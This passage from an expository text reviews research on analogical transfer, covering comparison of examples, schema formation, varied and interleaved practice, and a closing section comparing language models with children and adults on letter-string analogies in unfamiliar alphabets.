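| Obstacle | A large force on one road would set off the mines | Nobody has a large enough bucket | The full force cannot go along one path |
| Half-measure | One small group would fail | One bucketful has no effect | One small force is too weak |
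| Plan | Small groups take different roads and arrive together | People stand in a circle and throw together | Send many small forces from different directions at the same time |
| Result | The fortress falls | The fire dies down | The forces together overcome the target |

The obstacle row changes the most. The general has enough troops but would lose them by sending them down one road, whereas the fire chief has no way of delivering enough water at once. These reasons have almost nothing in common, so the schema keeps only their shared effect, which is that the full force can't be applied along one path. Dropping the reasons also removes the worst difficulty in mapping the general's story directly onto the radiation problem, where the army corresponds to the rays in most places but to the healthy tissue in one. The schema leaves out what a strong force would damage, and whether it would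 damage anything, so the doctor's problem fits it without a contradiction.

The schema also leaves out why the forces need to come from different directions. The general needs several roads because each can carry only a small group safely, and the doctor needs several directions for much the same reason. But the people with buckets stand in a circle because it is a convenient way to surround a fire. A student who treats the circle as an incidental detail could learn only "use many small forces together", which would not protect the healthy tissue if all the rays took the same path.

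Alignment also does not guarantee that the shared parts are the ones that matter. In both stories a heroic leader takes charge and succeeds, and many students wrote about this instead of the method. Their answer was reasonable, since they had just read two stories and did not know that a medical problem would follow. A preference for connected systems should make this answer less likely, because the leader's heroism does not explain why the plan succeeds, but that preference is evidently often too weak.

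Hummel and Holyoak (1996) proposed a mechanism for this kind of abstraction in *LISA*. In their network, each person or thing activates units that stand for parts of its meaning. When the general and the fire chief are active together, a unit such as "person in charge" receives activation from both, while "military" receives it only from the general. The network builds a new element for the schema and connects it mainly to the most active units. The schema therefore keeps what the two have in common without a separate step to find it.

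A more recent model, presented in *Few-Shot Learning of Visual Compositional Concepts through Probabilistic Schema Induction* (Lee, Webb and colleagues, 2025), combines deep learning with analogical mapping to learn concepts from pictures. It represents each picture as a set of objects and the relations between them, maps a handful of examples of a concept onto one another, and combines the matching parts into a schema. It then classifies a new picture by how well the picture maps onto each schema. Similar objects and similar relations both count towards the match, but the model can change their weights, and it gives more weight to relations that distinguish one concept from another.

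In principle, this addresses the problem of the heroic leader. If many stories have a hero and only some have converging forces, a learner who has to tell the two kinds apart can discover that the presence of a hero does not distinguish them. The model performed more like people than did a comparison model that averaged unstructured lists of visual features. But sorting pictures does not require applying a plan to a new problem, so these results support the account of how a schema forms more than any account of how a person thinks of it later.

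### Is it the comparison or the extra work?

Students who compare two stories also spend longer on them, and this alone might explain why they do better. Catrambone and Holyoak looked into this in their 1989 study, first with 77 students at the University of Michigan. Half read the general's story and the fire chief's, and the rest read one of these with the unrelated story about the wine merchant. All wrote summaries, and half of each group also described how their two stories were similar.

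| Stories and task | Solved before the hint | Solved before or after the hint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two convergence stories, compared | 47% | 68% |
| Two convergence stories, not compared | 16% | 74% |
| One convergence story and an unrelated one, compared | 16% | 53% |
| One convergence story and an unrelated one, not compared | 25% | 30% |

Before the hint, students who had read two relevant stories without comparing them showed no more spontaneous transfer than students who had read only one. After the hint, they did as well as students who had compared the stories. They had therefore stored what they needed, and comparison mainly helped students see that it applied.

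The third row suggests that not just any extra work would have helped. These students also searched for similarities, but between the convergence story and the unrelated one, and this did not help them before the hint. Their total was 53%, compared with 30% for those who skipped the comparison, so working harder on a story may make it easier to use later, though that difference could be chance. Extra effort could still explain the benefit of comparison, because these students had only one useful story to work on. Comparing the stories may also have made students more likely to guess that the experimenter wanted them to use what the stories shared.

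Catrambone and Holyoak designed their second experiment to deal with both points. Students who did not compare the stories summarised them a second time from memory, so both groups did a similar amount of work. All the students then spent about 30 minutes on a questionnaire for what they understood to be a different study. Some went straight to the radiation problem, while others came back a week later and did it in another room. In the third experiment, the researchers kept this design but reworded one sentence of the problem. The original said a sustained large dose of rays would destroy the tumour. The new one said the rays had to reach it "all at once", which is closer to what happens in the stories.

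| Solved before the hint | Compared | Not compared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original wording, after 30 minutes | 11% | 10% |
| Original wording, after a week | 7% | 6% |
| New wording, after 30 minutes | 20% | 10% |
| New wording, after a week | 23% | 15% |

With the original wording, the benefit of comparison was gone after 30 minutes. Transfer was so rare in every group that the experiment could not separate the effect of comparison from that of effort, as Catrambone and Holyoak acknowledged. They thought the change of context caused most of the decline, because waiting a week made little further difference to spontaneous transfer. Students still remembered the stories, and when given a hint, 65% of those tested after 30 minutes and 42% of those tested after a week found the solution.

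The new wording produced no reliable advantage for comparison as a whole, but it did produce one for students whose comparisons had included part of the method. Six of the 15 students who had mentioned small forces, different directions or simultaneous action solved the problem without a hint, compared with one of the 18 who had mentioned none of these. With the original wording, students who had written such descriptions did no better than the rest before the hint. So people may have a schema and still not think of it unless something in the new problem reminds them of it. In an unpublished experiment that Catrambone and Holyoak describe, the benefit came from the phrase about the rays arriving together, and changing "dose" to "intensity" made no difference.

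### Getting transfer to last a week

Because many students had written about heroes, Catrambone and Holyoak used questions to guide the comparison in their fourth experiment. One group answered questions about similarities between the goals, the obstacles and the methods. Another group answered more detailed questions, such as why it was important that the soldiers, or the water, arrived at the same time. This second group also worked on a third convergence problem, about an aquarium, and then read its solution. Half of each group later received the radiation problem in its original wording and half in the new wording.

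| Solved before the hint | Original wording | New wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General questions, two stories | 10% | 10% |
| Detailed questions, two stories and the aquarium problem | 18% | 53% |

None of the 16 students in a control group found the solution. The detailed questions changed what students noticed. Of those who answered them, 86% mentioned small forces or surrounding the target, compared with 26% of those who answered the general questions.

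The low figures for the general questions are surprising because every student in both groups, after answering, had read model answers that contained the whole convergence method and then tried to reproduce them from memory. The students given the general questions had therefore compared two examples and practised a correct description of what the examples shared. Yet only one in ten applied the method to the tumour problem without being told to, and more than half did not apply it even when told.

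In their fifth experiment, Catrambone and Holyoak kept the detailed questions and the new wording. Eleven students read and compared three stories, including the aquarium problem written out with its solution. Another 12 compared two stories and solved the aquarium problem themselves. A week later, after 15 minutes on an unrelated task, 64% of the first group and 83% of the second solved the radiation problem without a hint. After a hint, 21 of the 23 students had solved it. The difference between the groups before the hint could easily be chance, so students may not need to solve the third problem themselves.

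Overall, 74% of these students transferred the solution spontaneously, against 7% and 23% of the students in the second and third experiments who had compared two stories and waited a week. This is the best evidence that people can think of a distant analogue after a long delay and in a new setting. But the experiment was small, and no group went without any of the aids, so we can't tell how much the third story, the questions or the new sentence in the problem each contributed. The experiment shows that intensive teaching can produce lasting transfer, but because no group studied the three stories without comparing them, it doesn't show how much of that transfer comes from comparison.

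### Negotiators who compare cases

Much of the evidence that comparing examples works better than studying them separately with equal care comes from research on teaching people to negotiate. In 1999, Jeffrey Loewenstein, Leigh Thompson and Dedre Gentner taught management students strategies including the contingent contract, which is useful when two sides disagree about the future. Suppose a producer expects a play to sell out and the theatre's owner doubts it. Instead of arguing about ticket sales, they can agree that the producer's payment will depend on how many tickets they sell. Each side then expects to do well out of the deal.

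The students read two cases that used the same strategy in different businesses. Some compared the cases, while others considered each one separately. They then negotiated face to face over a new deal. Those who had compared the cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy. Since the others had read and written about the same material, exposure and general effort are unlikely to explain the difference. Alfieri and colleagues calculated an effect of 0.74 standard deviations for one experiment in this study and 0.55 for a larger experiment that the study's three researchers published in 2003.

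The result does not always appear. In another 2003 paper, the three researchers found a marked advantage (0.58) when undergraduates compared two cases instead of studying them one by one. The last experiment in that paper varied how much help people had with the comparison. Alfieri and colleagues' average effect for that experiment was close to zero (0.07), although people with more help transferred the strategy more often. Asking people to compare two cases may not help much if they are unsure what to look for, as also happened with the students who wrote about heroes. In Snoddy and Kurtz's experiment on protecting against hackers, students who had compared two cases did hardly better without a hint than students who had read no cases.

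Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Jon Star taught seventh-grade students two methods for solving the same equation. Some students saw the methods side by side and explained why both gave the right answer and which was better. Others studied them one after the other. The first group improved more at solving equations and at using different methods flexibly, but both groups gained about equally in their understanding of the ideas behind the methods. Because the students compared different solutions to the same problem, they were learning when to prefer a method more than they were extracting one schema from two stories. *The Power of Comparison in Mathematics Instruction* (Rittle-Johnson, Star and Durkin, 2017) treats both kinds of comparison as examples of a general benefit, seen in learners ranging from babies telling dogs from cats to business students learning about contracts.

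### Comparing now to recall something old

In all these experiments, people compared examples before they saw the new problem. But adults stored most of what they know long ago, without any helpful comparison. In *Reviving inert knowledge*, Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) asked whether comparing examples now can help people retrieve those older memories.

People read two negotiation cases based on the same principle and either compared them or studied them separately. They then tried to recall an example of the principle from their own lives. Those who had compared the cases recalled more examples that matched the principle. Alfieri and colleagues estimated the effects at 0.51, 1.05 and 0.65 standard deviations in three experiments. Nobody can check what else was in these people's memories, so Gentner and colleagues also ran experiments in which they supplied the earlier cases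 themselves, and found the same pattern.

A schema can evidently work as a cue for memories that a person stored before having the schema. The MAC/FAC model offers a simple explanation. In the example given earlier, a person facing the radiation problem had three memories, and its mentions of a doctor, rays and a body gave the swallowed coin a score of 11 and the general's story a score of 3. Suppose the person now searches memory with a schema that contains only "overcome" and "prevent", each with a count of 1. The scores become:

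- Swallowed coin: (1 × 0) + (1 × 0) = 0
- Light bulb: (1 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1
- General: (1 × 2) + (1 × 1) = 3

The general's story has the same score as before, but irrelevant memories no longer compete with it, because the schema contains no doctors or rays for them to match.

The same sum suggests why a schema stored in memory might not help much when the cue is an ordinary problem. Matched against the full radiation problem, the schema would score only 2, while the swallowed coin would still score 11. These counts are invented, and a raw total favours longer descriptions, but the model fits Catrambone and Holyoak's finding that students with a decent schema needed a sentence in the problem that pointed towards it.

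People in the late-comparison experiments knew they were supposed to search their memories, so the task was closer to the radiation problem with a hint than without one. The results therefore don't establish that an old memory would come back unprompted. But they do suggest that someone who is stuck on a problem and willing to search could look for a second problem like it, work out what the two have in common, and use that to search for a past case.

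### How large the benefit is

Alfieri and colleagues combined the results of 57 experiments with children and adults, in laboratories and classrooms. On average, people who compared cases scored half a standard deviation higher than people who learned in other ways (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.56). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who compared cases would do better than about 69% of those who learned in other ways.

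That average combines experiments with different control conditions. Some tested comparison against studying the same cases one at a time, which is the fair test of comparison itself. Others tested it against a single case, an ordinary lesson or no study at all, and some of the benefit in those experiments must come from having more to learn from. The interval is also too narrow, because the calculation treats all 336 tests as independent when many were done on the same people. One experiment may appear twice, since a 2004 paper by Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson and the first experiment in *Reviving inert knowledge* have the same effect, the same interval and almost the same group sizes. Correcting these problems is unlikely to eliminate a benefit of half a standard deviation.

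Benefits were larger in experiments where people looked for similarities, the material was perceptual, the test came immediately, or people learned the general principle after making the comparison. The effect of an immediate test agrees with Catrambone and Holyoak's findings. Alfieri and colleagues' figures for their first three experiments were 0.35, 0.25 and 0.15, each compatible with no effect.

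The review also bears on whether people who compare examples form a schema, as Gick and Holyoak thought, or only come to understand each case better. Alfieri and colleagues reasoned that a schema should help most with new problems that look very different from the cases, whereas a better grasp of the cases should help only with problems that resemble them. But the size of the benefit did not reliably depend on the kind of test. This counts somewhat against the view that people gain only a better grasp of the cases, but it gives no particular support to the prediction that distant problems benefit most. Both things may happen at once, and they would be hard to separate, because someone who sees why the general divided his army has already begun to see what he has in common with the fire chief.

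### Teaching a rule along with examples

If a teacher should state the principle after the comparison, it might seem that they could skip the comparison and just teach the rule. Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett tested this in 1986 with the law of large numbers, a statistical rule which says that a large sample is a better guide than a small one. For example, a traveller who has a superb meal at a restaurant and a mediocre one on returning need not conclude that the cook has changed, because one meal is a small sample and the first may have been unusually good.

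Some people learned the rule in abstract terms, others saw how to apply it to a few example problems, and a third group received both kinds of training. All three groups then gave more and better statistical answers to everyday problems than people without training, and the group with both kinds did best. People who had learned from examples of one type of problem improved just as much on other types. In a further experiment, the researchers telephoned students on a statistics course at home for what seemed to be a survey about sport. Students called near the end of the course reasoned more statistically about a baseball question than those called at the start, though nothing in the call suggested a link to the course.

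Catrambone and Holyoak cite this work, along with the lessons on algebra and physics, as evidence that abstract rules combined with examples can produce substantial spontaneous transfer. The result is much more encouraging than Gick and Holyoak's result with a single story and a stated principle. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett's explanation is that people already have a rough version of the law of large numbers, so training only has to sharpen it. Few people have a rough version of the convergence solution before the experiment. The statistics students had also studied their subject for a term, while Gick and Holyoak's participants had spent three minutes on a story.

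Transfer to other types of problem was less complete after a delay. Fong and Nisbett reported in 1991 that people who learned the rule through examples of one type did equally well on another type when tested immediately. Two weeks later, they did best on the type they had practised, but they still did better on the other type than people without training.

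## What varied examples add, and when variety hurts

The stories of the general and the fire chief have so little in common that a reader who compares them drops most of the details specific to war or firefighting. If the second story had also been about a general attacking a fortress, the reader would have had no reason to leave soldiers out of the schema. What people can learn from a set of examples therefore depends on how the examples differ, as well as on how many there are.

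### How varied examples remove accidental features

A learner often cannot tell from a single example which features are irrelevant to why the solution works. Each further example with the same solution can rule some of them out.

A small calculation, which is our own illustration, shows how much the variety of the examples matters. Suppose the first example has m irrelevant features, and each later example shares any given one of them with probability q, independently of the others. A feature is common to all k examples only if the other k − 1 examples all share it, which has a probability of q^(k−1). The expected number of irrelevant features that all k examples share is therefore:

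m × q^(k−1)

With 20 irrelevant features to start with, the numbers fall like this:

| Examples seen | Similar examples (q = 0.9) | Varied examples (q = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 18 | 10 |
| 3 | 16.2 | 5 |
| 5 | 13.1 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 0.04 |

After five similar examples, about 13 of the 20 accidental features still look as if they could be part of the method, compared with about one after five varied examples. A learner needs six varied examples or 30 similar ones to get the expected number below one.

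Real features are not independent, since soldiers, forts and battles tend to appear together. If every example is a war story, q is 1 for anything military, and adding more war stories will never remove the military features. Comparing the general with the fire chief likewise failed to remove the heroic leader, because both stories have one. The calculation also assumes that the learner remembers the examples and matches their parts correctly, which becomes harder as the examples become less alike.

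Similar examples can also give learners a positive reason to believe that an accidental feature matters. *Unifying Principles of Generalization* (Wu, Meder and Schulz, 2024) describes a principle from Bayesian models of learning that learners should favour the smallest category that fits the examples. In the simplest version, each of a category's s members has probability 1/s of being the next example, so a given series of n examples has probability (1/s)^n.

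Suppose there are 100 convergence problems, ten of them about war. A particular sequence of three war examples has a probability of (1/10)³ if the category is "war problems" and (1/100)³ if it is "convergence problems", so it is 1,000 times as probable under the narrow category. A single example about a fire rules out the narrow category. This reasoning assumes that someone picked the examples from the category itself. A student who thinks the teacher just likes war stories has less reason to settle on the narrow category.

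### Four kinds of variability

Researchers in many fields have found that variety helps, but they have not always meant the same thing by it. Raviv, Lupyan and Green (2022), in *How variability shapes learning and generalization*, brought this work together and separated several kinds of variability. Cognition Today's *Why Variation in Practice & Learning improves skills dramatically* lists four, which we can illustrate with someone learning to serve in tennis:

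- Numerosity is the number of different examples, such as serving from ten spots instead of two.
- Heterogeneity is how much the examples differ, such as serving from spots far apart instead of close together.
- Contextual diversity is variation in the surrounding situation, such as practising on different courts or in different weather.
- Scheduling is the order and timing of practice, such as switching between spots instead of finishing with one before starting the next.

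Examples can also be more or less representative of the cases a learner will face later. Raviv and colleagues point out that more variable examples are often more representative. But a player who will only ever serve from one spot gets a less representative sample by practising from ten.

Raviv and colleagues found across these fields that variability makes learning harder at first but leads to more general and robust performance later. Their review covered more than 150 studies, according to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *The role of variability* (2022), but none compared the four kinds directly, so nobody knew which kind helps most. Researchers also disagree about why variety helps. It may show learners which features matter, as in the calculation above. It may lead people to draw a category's boundaries more widely by including unusual cases. Or it may strengthen memory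 by making people reconstruct what they know each time instead of repeating their last response.

### Varied problems and varied stories

Zhe Chen studied variety in the steps of a solution, using problems modelled on Luchins's water jars. All the problems had the same underlying structure and general solution, but some children received problems that needed similar procedures, while others received ones that needed different procedures.

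In a made-up set of problems, for example, a child could use jars of 5 and 8 units to measure out 13 units by adding and 3 by subtracting, and could fill a 4-unit jar three times to measure out 12. Each time, the child has to find a combination of jars that gives the target, but the steps differ.

In Chen's study, children given problems with varied procedures were more likely to form a general schema and to solve new problems that needed an unfamiliar procedure. In Luchins's practice problems, one formula always worked. Chen's result suggests that people kept using that formula too long partly because the practice never showed them that jars could be combined in other ways.

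In 1996, Jill Quilici and Richard Mayer tested whether varying the stories in example problems would help students learn to recognise types of statistics problem. A *t*-test compares the averages of two groups, a correlation measures how closely two quantities go together, and a chi-squared test compares counts in different categories. In one set of examples, each test had its own kind of story. For example, every *t*-test might be about typists and every correlation about rainfall. In the other set, the same few stories appeared with all three tests. Students who studied the second set were more likely to sort new problems by the test each problem required and less likely to sort them by story.

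This is good evidence for the elimination account because both groups studied the same number of examples. A student could tell the examples in the first set apart by their stories alone, whereas the stories in the second set gave no clue to the test. But seeing examples does not always help people sort problems. When 192 university students later practised sorting 12 problems into the same three types, explanations of whether each answer was right improved how well they sorted problems afterwards, while seeing one or three examples of each type did not.

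Even infants can benefit from variety. The introduction to Thomas Gorman's dissertation on varied practice describes an experiment by Lynn Perry and colleagues (2010), who taught infants the names of objects over nine weeks. Some infants saw three similar objects for each name, and others saw three dissimilar ones. All learned the names, but those who had seen dissimilar objects were better at applying them to new objects of the same kind. They also had a more precise sense of when shape is a good guide to a name, using it for new solid objects but not for non-solid things, whereas the other infants tended to rely on shape for both.

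### Variety in what people see

Perceptual learning is getting better, with practice, at telling similar sights or sounds apart. The improvement often doesn't carry over to even slightly different cases, and Manenti and colleagues (2023) tested whether variety could change this. Over several days, 28 people practised judging which way a striped pattern tilted. Some always saw stripes of one width, while others saw three widths mixed together. The width didn't affect the correct answer. Half the people judged small, difficult tilts (0.5 to 2.75 degrees), and the other half judged larger ones (3 to 5.25 degrees).

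The researchers then tested everyone with a new stripe width, and again with the pattern in a new part of the visual field. The table gives an index of how specific the learning was to the practised conditions. A value of 0 or below means all the improvement carried over, and higher values mean less of it did.

| Practice | New stripe width | New width and new location |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard judgements, one width | 0.35 | 0.72 |
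| Hard judgements, three widths | −0.56 | −0.20 |
| Easier judgements, one width | −0.06 | 0.50 |
| Easier judgements, three widths | −0.35 | −0.31 |

After practice with one width, the group doing hard judgements lost some of its improvement when the width changed, and neither group carried its full improvement to the new location. After practice with three widths, both groups carried over all of their improvement. People improved on the practised task by about the same amount with one width as with three, so variety often slows learning but does not always do so, although the groups were small enough that a modest difference could have gone undetected.

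The new width lay between two of the three practised widths, so people might only have been interpolating. Manenti and colleagues trained another group on widths that did not surround the new one, and again found better transfer than after practice with one width.

But the benefit may depend on which irrelevant feature varies. *Task-Irrelevant Phase but not Contrast Variability Unlocks Generalization in Visual Perceptual Learning* describes a related experiment in which varying the phase of the stripes (where the light and dark bands fall) helped people transfer what they had learned to a new location, but varying the contrast between the bands did not. The sample was small and the experiment covered only a narrow range of each feature, so a wider range of contrasts might give a different result.

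### Mixing the order of examples

A teacher can also change the order of the examples without changing the examples themselves. In blocked practice, students finish all the examples of one type before starting the next, while in interleaved practice the types alternate. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 59 studies comparing the two, Matthias Brunmair and Tobias Richter found that people who had interleaved practice scored an average of 0.42 standard deviations higher on later tests.

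The benefit of interleaving varied widely with the material. It was 0.67 standard deviations for learning to recognise painters' styles and 0.34 for mathematical tasks, but in studies that used words, blocked practice was better by 0.39. Interleaving helped most when the categories looked alike and the examples within each category looked different.

That pattern makes sense if people mostly notice what differs between one example and the next. When two painters have similar styles, alternating their pictures draws attention to the few features that separate them. A student who sees ten pictures by one painter in a row may notice what those ten share, without learning whether other painters' pictures share it. Interleaving therefore mainly helps people tell categories apart, whereas comparing the stories of the general and the fire chief helps them find what members of one category have in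 common.

Presentation order can also make the same examples seem more varied. Gorman describes an experiment by Yasuaki Sakamoto and colleagues (2008) in which people learned two categories of lines that differed only in length. Both categories had the same spread of lengths, but people saw one in order of length, with small steps between lines, and the other in random order, with larger jumps. When a new line's length fell between the two categories, people were more likely to put it in the one they had learned in random order.

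### A general rule or a wider sense of what is similar

The idea that varied practice builds a schema has been especially influential in research on movement. In 1975, Richard Schmidt proposed that people have a general programme for a type of movement, such as an underhand throw, and learn rules for adjusting it to each case. If he is right, people who practise throwing from several distances should learn a better rule than people who practise from one.

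In 1978, Robert Kerr and Bernard Booth had children aged 8 and 12 throw bean bags at a target they couldn't see, letting them look at the result after each throw. Some children practised from 3 feet away, and others from 2 and 4 feet. Twelve weeks later, all of them threw from 3 feet. The children who had practised from 2 and 4 feet did better than those who had practised only from 3 feet.

This striking result has not proved reliable. As Gorman recounts, Chéla Willey and Zili Liu (2018) ran a similar experiment with adults. Varied practice helped at distances that were new to everyone, but gave no advantage at the distance the other group had practised. The adults also practised far more than the children had, so the experiment was not an exact replication.

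Gorman and Goldstone (2022), in *An instance-based model account of the benefits of varied practice in visuomotor skills*, looked for the same effect in a computer game in which people launched a ball at a target. In their first experiment, one group practised from a distance of 760 units and the other from 610 and 910. From 835 units, which was new to both groups, the varied group missed the centre of the target by 197 units on average and the single-distance group by 249. The varied group also did better from 760 units (167 against 207), although only the single-distance group had practised there.

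The varied group's two distances lay on either side of the new one, which may have helped. The second experiment therefore compared a varied group with six groups that each practised from a different distance. The varied group again did better overall and at new distances, but its advantage at the distances the other groups had practised could have been due to chance. In both experiments, Gorman and Goldstone excluded about a third of the students, mostly for very poor performance or signs of not trying.

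A schema would explain these results, but Gorman and Goldstone showed that a simpler account can too. Suppose people store every throw separately and use a stored throw to the extent that it resembles the one they now need. If d measures how far apart the two throws are in speed and direction, their similarity is:

e^(−c × d²)

The number c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. For two throws that are 2 units apart, the similarity is 0.02 if c is 1 and 0.37 if c is 0.25. A person with a small c applies each stored throw to a much wider range of new throws. When Gorman and Goldstone used one value of c for everyone, the varied group still did better than expected from similarity to its stored throws. When they fitted a separate value for each type of practice, the difference between the groups was no longer reliable.

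On this account, variety teaches people that the next throw may differ from the last, so they treat a wider range of throws as relevant without having learned a rule. The fit does not prove this, because the researchers chose the values of c to match performance on the test. But it does show that wider transfer after varied practice does not by itself establish that people have formed a schema. *Anticipated variability increases generalization of predictive learning* (Ram, Grinfeld and Liberman, 2024) provides some independent support. In its experiments, people generalised more widely when they merely expected later cases to be more variable.

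A broader sense of similarity might be enough to explain how someone throws a ball from a new distance. It would less easily explain how someone applies a solution involving an army to a problem involving a ray, because the two cases share relations but almost nothing a person could measure as a distance.

### When learners cannot see what the examples share

Gorman lists many studies in which variety had no effect or did harm. Whether it helps seems to depend on whether learners can find what the examples have in common, how much useful practice they give up for variety, and whether the examples vary in the way later cases will.

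Laura Kotovsky and Dedre Gentner studied the first of these conditions in young children. Their 1996 experiments used simple patterns, such as a small circle, a large circle and another small circle. It is fairly easy to match this with a small, a large and a small square, but much harder to match it with a light, a dark and a light square, because the pattern is now in the shading, not the size. Four-year-olds had great difficulty with the harder matches, but did better if they had first worked through the easy ones.

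When two examples look alike, a child can easily pair their parts and may then notice the relation they share. The child can then look for that relation in examples that look less alike. Gentner and Kotovsky call this process progressive alignment. Comparing similar examples does little to help a learner discard the accidental features they share, but those features can help a beginner line the examples up.

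If this is right, people who already know what relation to look for should be able to start with varied examples. Braithwaite and Goldstone tested this in *Benefits of Variation Increase with Preparation*, using 215 university students and a type of counting problem. For example, if five friends each choose one of six meals, there are 6⁵ ways for them to order, because each friend has six options. In general, the answer is the number of options raised to the power of the number of choices. The formula is easy, but students have to work out which number is the base and which is the exponent.

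Some students studied six examples with the same kind of story, either people choosing objects or objects selected in sequence, such as the notes of a melody. The others studied three of each kind. Before studying the examples, two thirds of the students had a lesson on the structure of the problems that did not teach the formula. In one version of the lesson, they completed sentences of the form "For each of the ___, one of the ___ is chosen". In the other, they matched the problem to a picture of a combination lock. The table shows each group's gain, in percentage points, between tests at the start and end.

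| Preparation | Similar examples | Varied examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.4 | 1.9 |
| Combination lock | 10.9 | 8.8 |
| Sentences | 7.0 | 17.4 |

Varied examples were reliably better only after the lesson with sentences. The differences in the other two rows could be chance, so the experiment does not show that variety harmed unprepared students. In an earlier study by Braithwaite and Goldstone, students who had encountered the topic before learned more from varied examples, while students new to it tended to learn more from similar ones. That fits the same explanation, but students with more knowledge may also differ in other ways, so the researchers later provided the preparation themselves.

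The combination lock did make the six examples easier. Students who prepared with it answered 87% correctly, compared with 73% for students with no preparation. Braithwaite and Goldstone suspect it made the examples too easy, so that students could answer without thinking much about the structure.

The final test also included problems that reversed the usual roles. For example, if a king divides five provinces among seven children and each province goes to one child, the answer is 7⁵. Here people are the options, while in the restaurant problem they made the choices. Scores on these reversed problems fell slightly after training, while scores on every other kind rose. The drop came from students whose first example was about people choosing objects, who seem to have learned that the number of people is always the exponent. Varied examples can remove an accidental link like this only if at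 least one of them breaks it, and neither set included an example with people as the options.

Experience seems to matter for physical skills too. Patricia Del Rey and colleagues reported in 1982 that people with a lot of athletic experience transferred a timing skill best after varied practice, while people with very little did best after constant practice. For some kinds of material, a gradual start may suit most people. *Training curricula and structured representations in human and machine learning* (Dekker, 2021) found that people learned categories with continuously varying members better if they began with typical examples. Dekker attributes this partly to imprecise perception, since a small error in perceiving a typical example is unlikely to put it in the wrong category. In a task that combined several rules, people also benefited from practising one rule at a time.

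### When variety takes the place of useful practice

The best-known evidence that variety helps people learn categories comes from a 1968 experiment by Michael Posner and Steven Keele. They started with a few dot patterns, such as a triangle or a letter, and made distorted versions by shifting the dots at random. One group learned to classify patterns with small shifts, and another learned patterns with larger shifts. The second group was then better at classifying new, heavily distorted patterns.

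However, Posner and Keele had everyone practise until they reached a set standard. The varied patterns were harder to learn, so that group tended to get more practice. When Mingjia Hu and Robert Nosofsky (2024) gave both groups the same number of trials, the result reversed. People who had learned from slightly distorted patterns were better at classifying new patterns at every level of distortion, including the highest. Hu and Nosofsky's originals were random arrangements of dots rather than familiar shapes, so Gorman cautions that the amount of practice may not be the only reason the results differed.

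A plausible reason why variety would not help with these dots is that each category has a single centre, and patterns close to the centre show most clearly where it is. Natural categories are often more complex. When Nosofsky and colleagues (2019) taught people ten categories of rock with equal amounts of practice, those who saw nine examples of each category classified new rocks better than those who saw three examples more often. Christopher Wahlheim and colleagues found a similar benefit for birds in 2012, but people who had seen fewer birds more often were better at classifying those birds. Hu and Nosofsky suggest that variety may help with more complex categories.

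Some results in throwing tasks also depend on how people use a fixed amount of practice. In *Impact of Training Variability on Visuomotor Function Learning and Extrapolation* (Gorman and Goldstone, 2024), each person made 90 practice throws, launching a ball at a wall so that it hit at a given speed. In the first experiment, the constant group practised only speeds of 800 to 1,000 units, while the varied group divided its throws between that range and two faster ones. Both groups then had to produce three slower speeds that neither had practised.

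The varied group missed the new speeds by an estimated 105 units more than the constant group did. In the second experiment, which reversed the fast and slow speeds, the difference was about 61 units. In the third, people were told only whether each throw was too hard, too soft or correct. The groups' errors on the new speeds were then almost equal, but people who had practised varied slow speeds were better at adjusting their throws to the speed requested.

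These experiments are weaker evidence against variety than they may seem. Both groups practised in the range closest to the new speeds, but the constant group made three times as many throws there. The varied group spent the rest of its practice on speeds further from the tested ones. In the earlier throwing experiments, where variety helped, the varied group's practice distances lay on either side of several of the new distances.

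Variety sometimes makes no difference when neither group has an advantage of this kind. Edward DeLosh and colleagues reported in 1997 that people who learned to predict one quantity from another did equally well on new values whether they had seen 8, 20 or 50 different pairs in the same number of trials. Even people who saw 8 pairs could estimate values between the ones they had studied. All three groups made similar errors beyond that range because their pairs came from within the same limits.

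## How language models handle analogies given in a prompt

Someone who meets the radiation problem days after reading the general's story has to recall the story before it can help. Language models usually don't have to recall the source in experiments, because the experimenter puts it in the same prompt as the target. Most of these experiments therefore resemble the one in which ten students could reread the story and knew they should use it. They test mapping and inference, but provide little evidence about whether a model would come up with a useful source from its training.

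The original radiation problem is a poor test even of mapping. The problem and its solution appear in decades of textbooks and papers, so a model may reproduce an answer from its training data. Researchers have dealt with this by inventing new problems or altering old ones, but an altered problem can be harder for reasons unrelated to analogy.

### Letter puzzles in unfamiliar alphabets

Researchers disagreed in 2023 and 2024 about how well GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023) handle analogies. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat college students on problems including letter puzzles, such as how `i j k l` should change if `a b c d` changes to `a b c e`. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet or replaced the letters with symbols, and the models did much worse than people. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that puzzles with an unfamiliar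 alphabet also require counting along a list, which GPT-4 did badly. GPT-4 solved such puzzles when it could write and run code to work out the positions.

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, compared models with children as well as adults, and separately tested whether the models could follow the order of each alphabet. Children aged seven to nine, adults and four models from 2024 solved five puzzles in the Latin alphabet, then puzzles with the same rules in Greek letters and in an invented alphabet of symbols. The symbols had a fixed order, beginning `* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ {`, and the children, adults and models were all given this order. For example, if `* @` changes to `* %`, then `~ $` changes to `~ {`.

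| Correct answers | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The alphabet made no reliable difference to people's scores, but every model did worse with Greek letters than with Latin ones, and worse still with symbols. GPT-4o scored 23 percentage points higher than the children with the Latin alphabet and 19 points lower with symbols.

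Stevenson and colleagues tested whether poor counting was the cause by asking the models to name the letter or symbol one or two places before or after a given one. Llama 3.1 did badly at this with symbols, so Webb's explanation may well apply to it. Claude 3.5 did about equally well in all three alphabets, yet its score on the analogies fell from 68% to 46%, so knowing the order of the symbols was not enough, at least for that model. When the puzzles used one rule at a time, all the models could repeat a symbol in any alphabet, but they had trouble with rules that required moving backwards or skipping a place.

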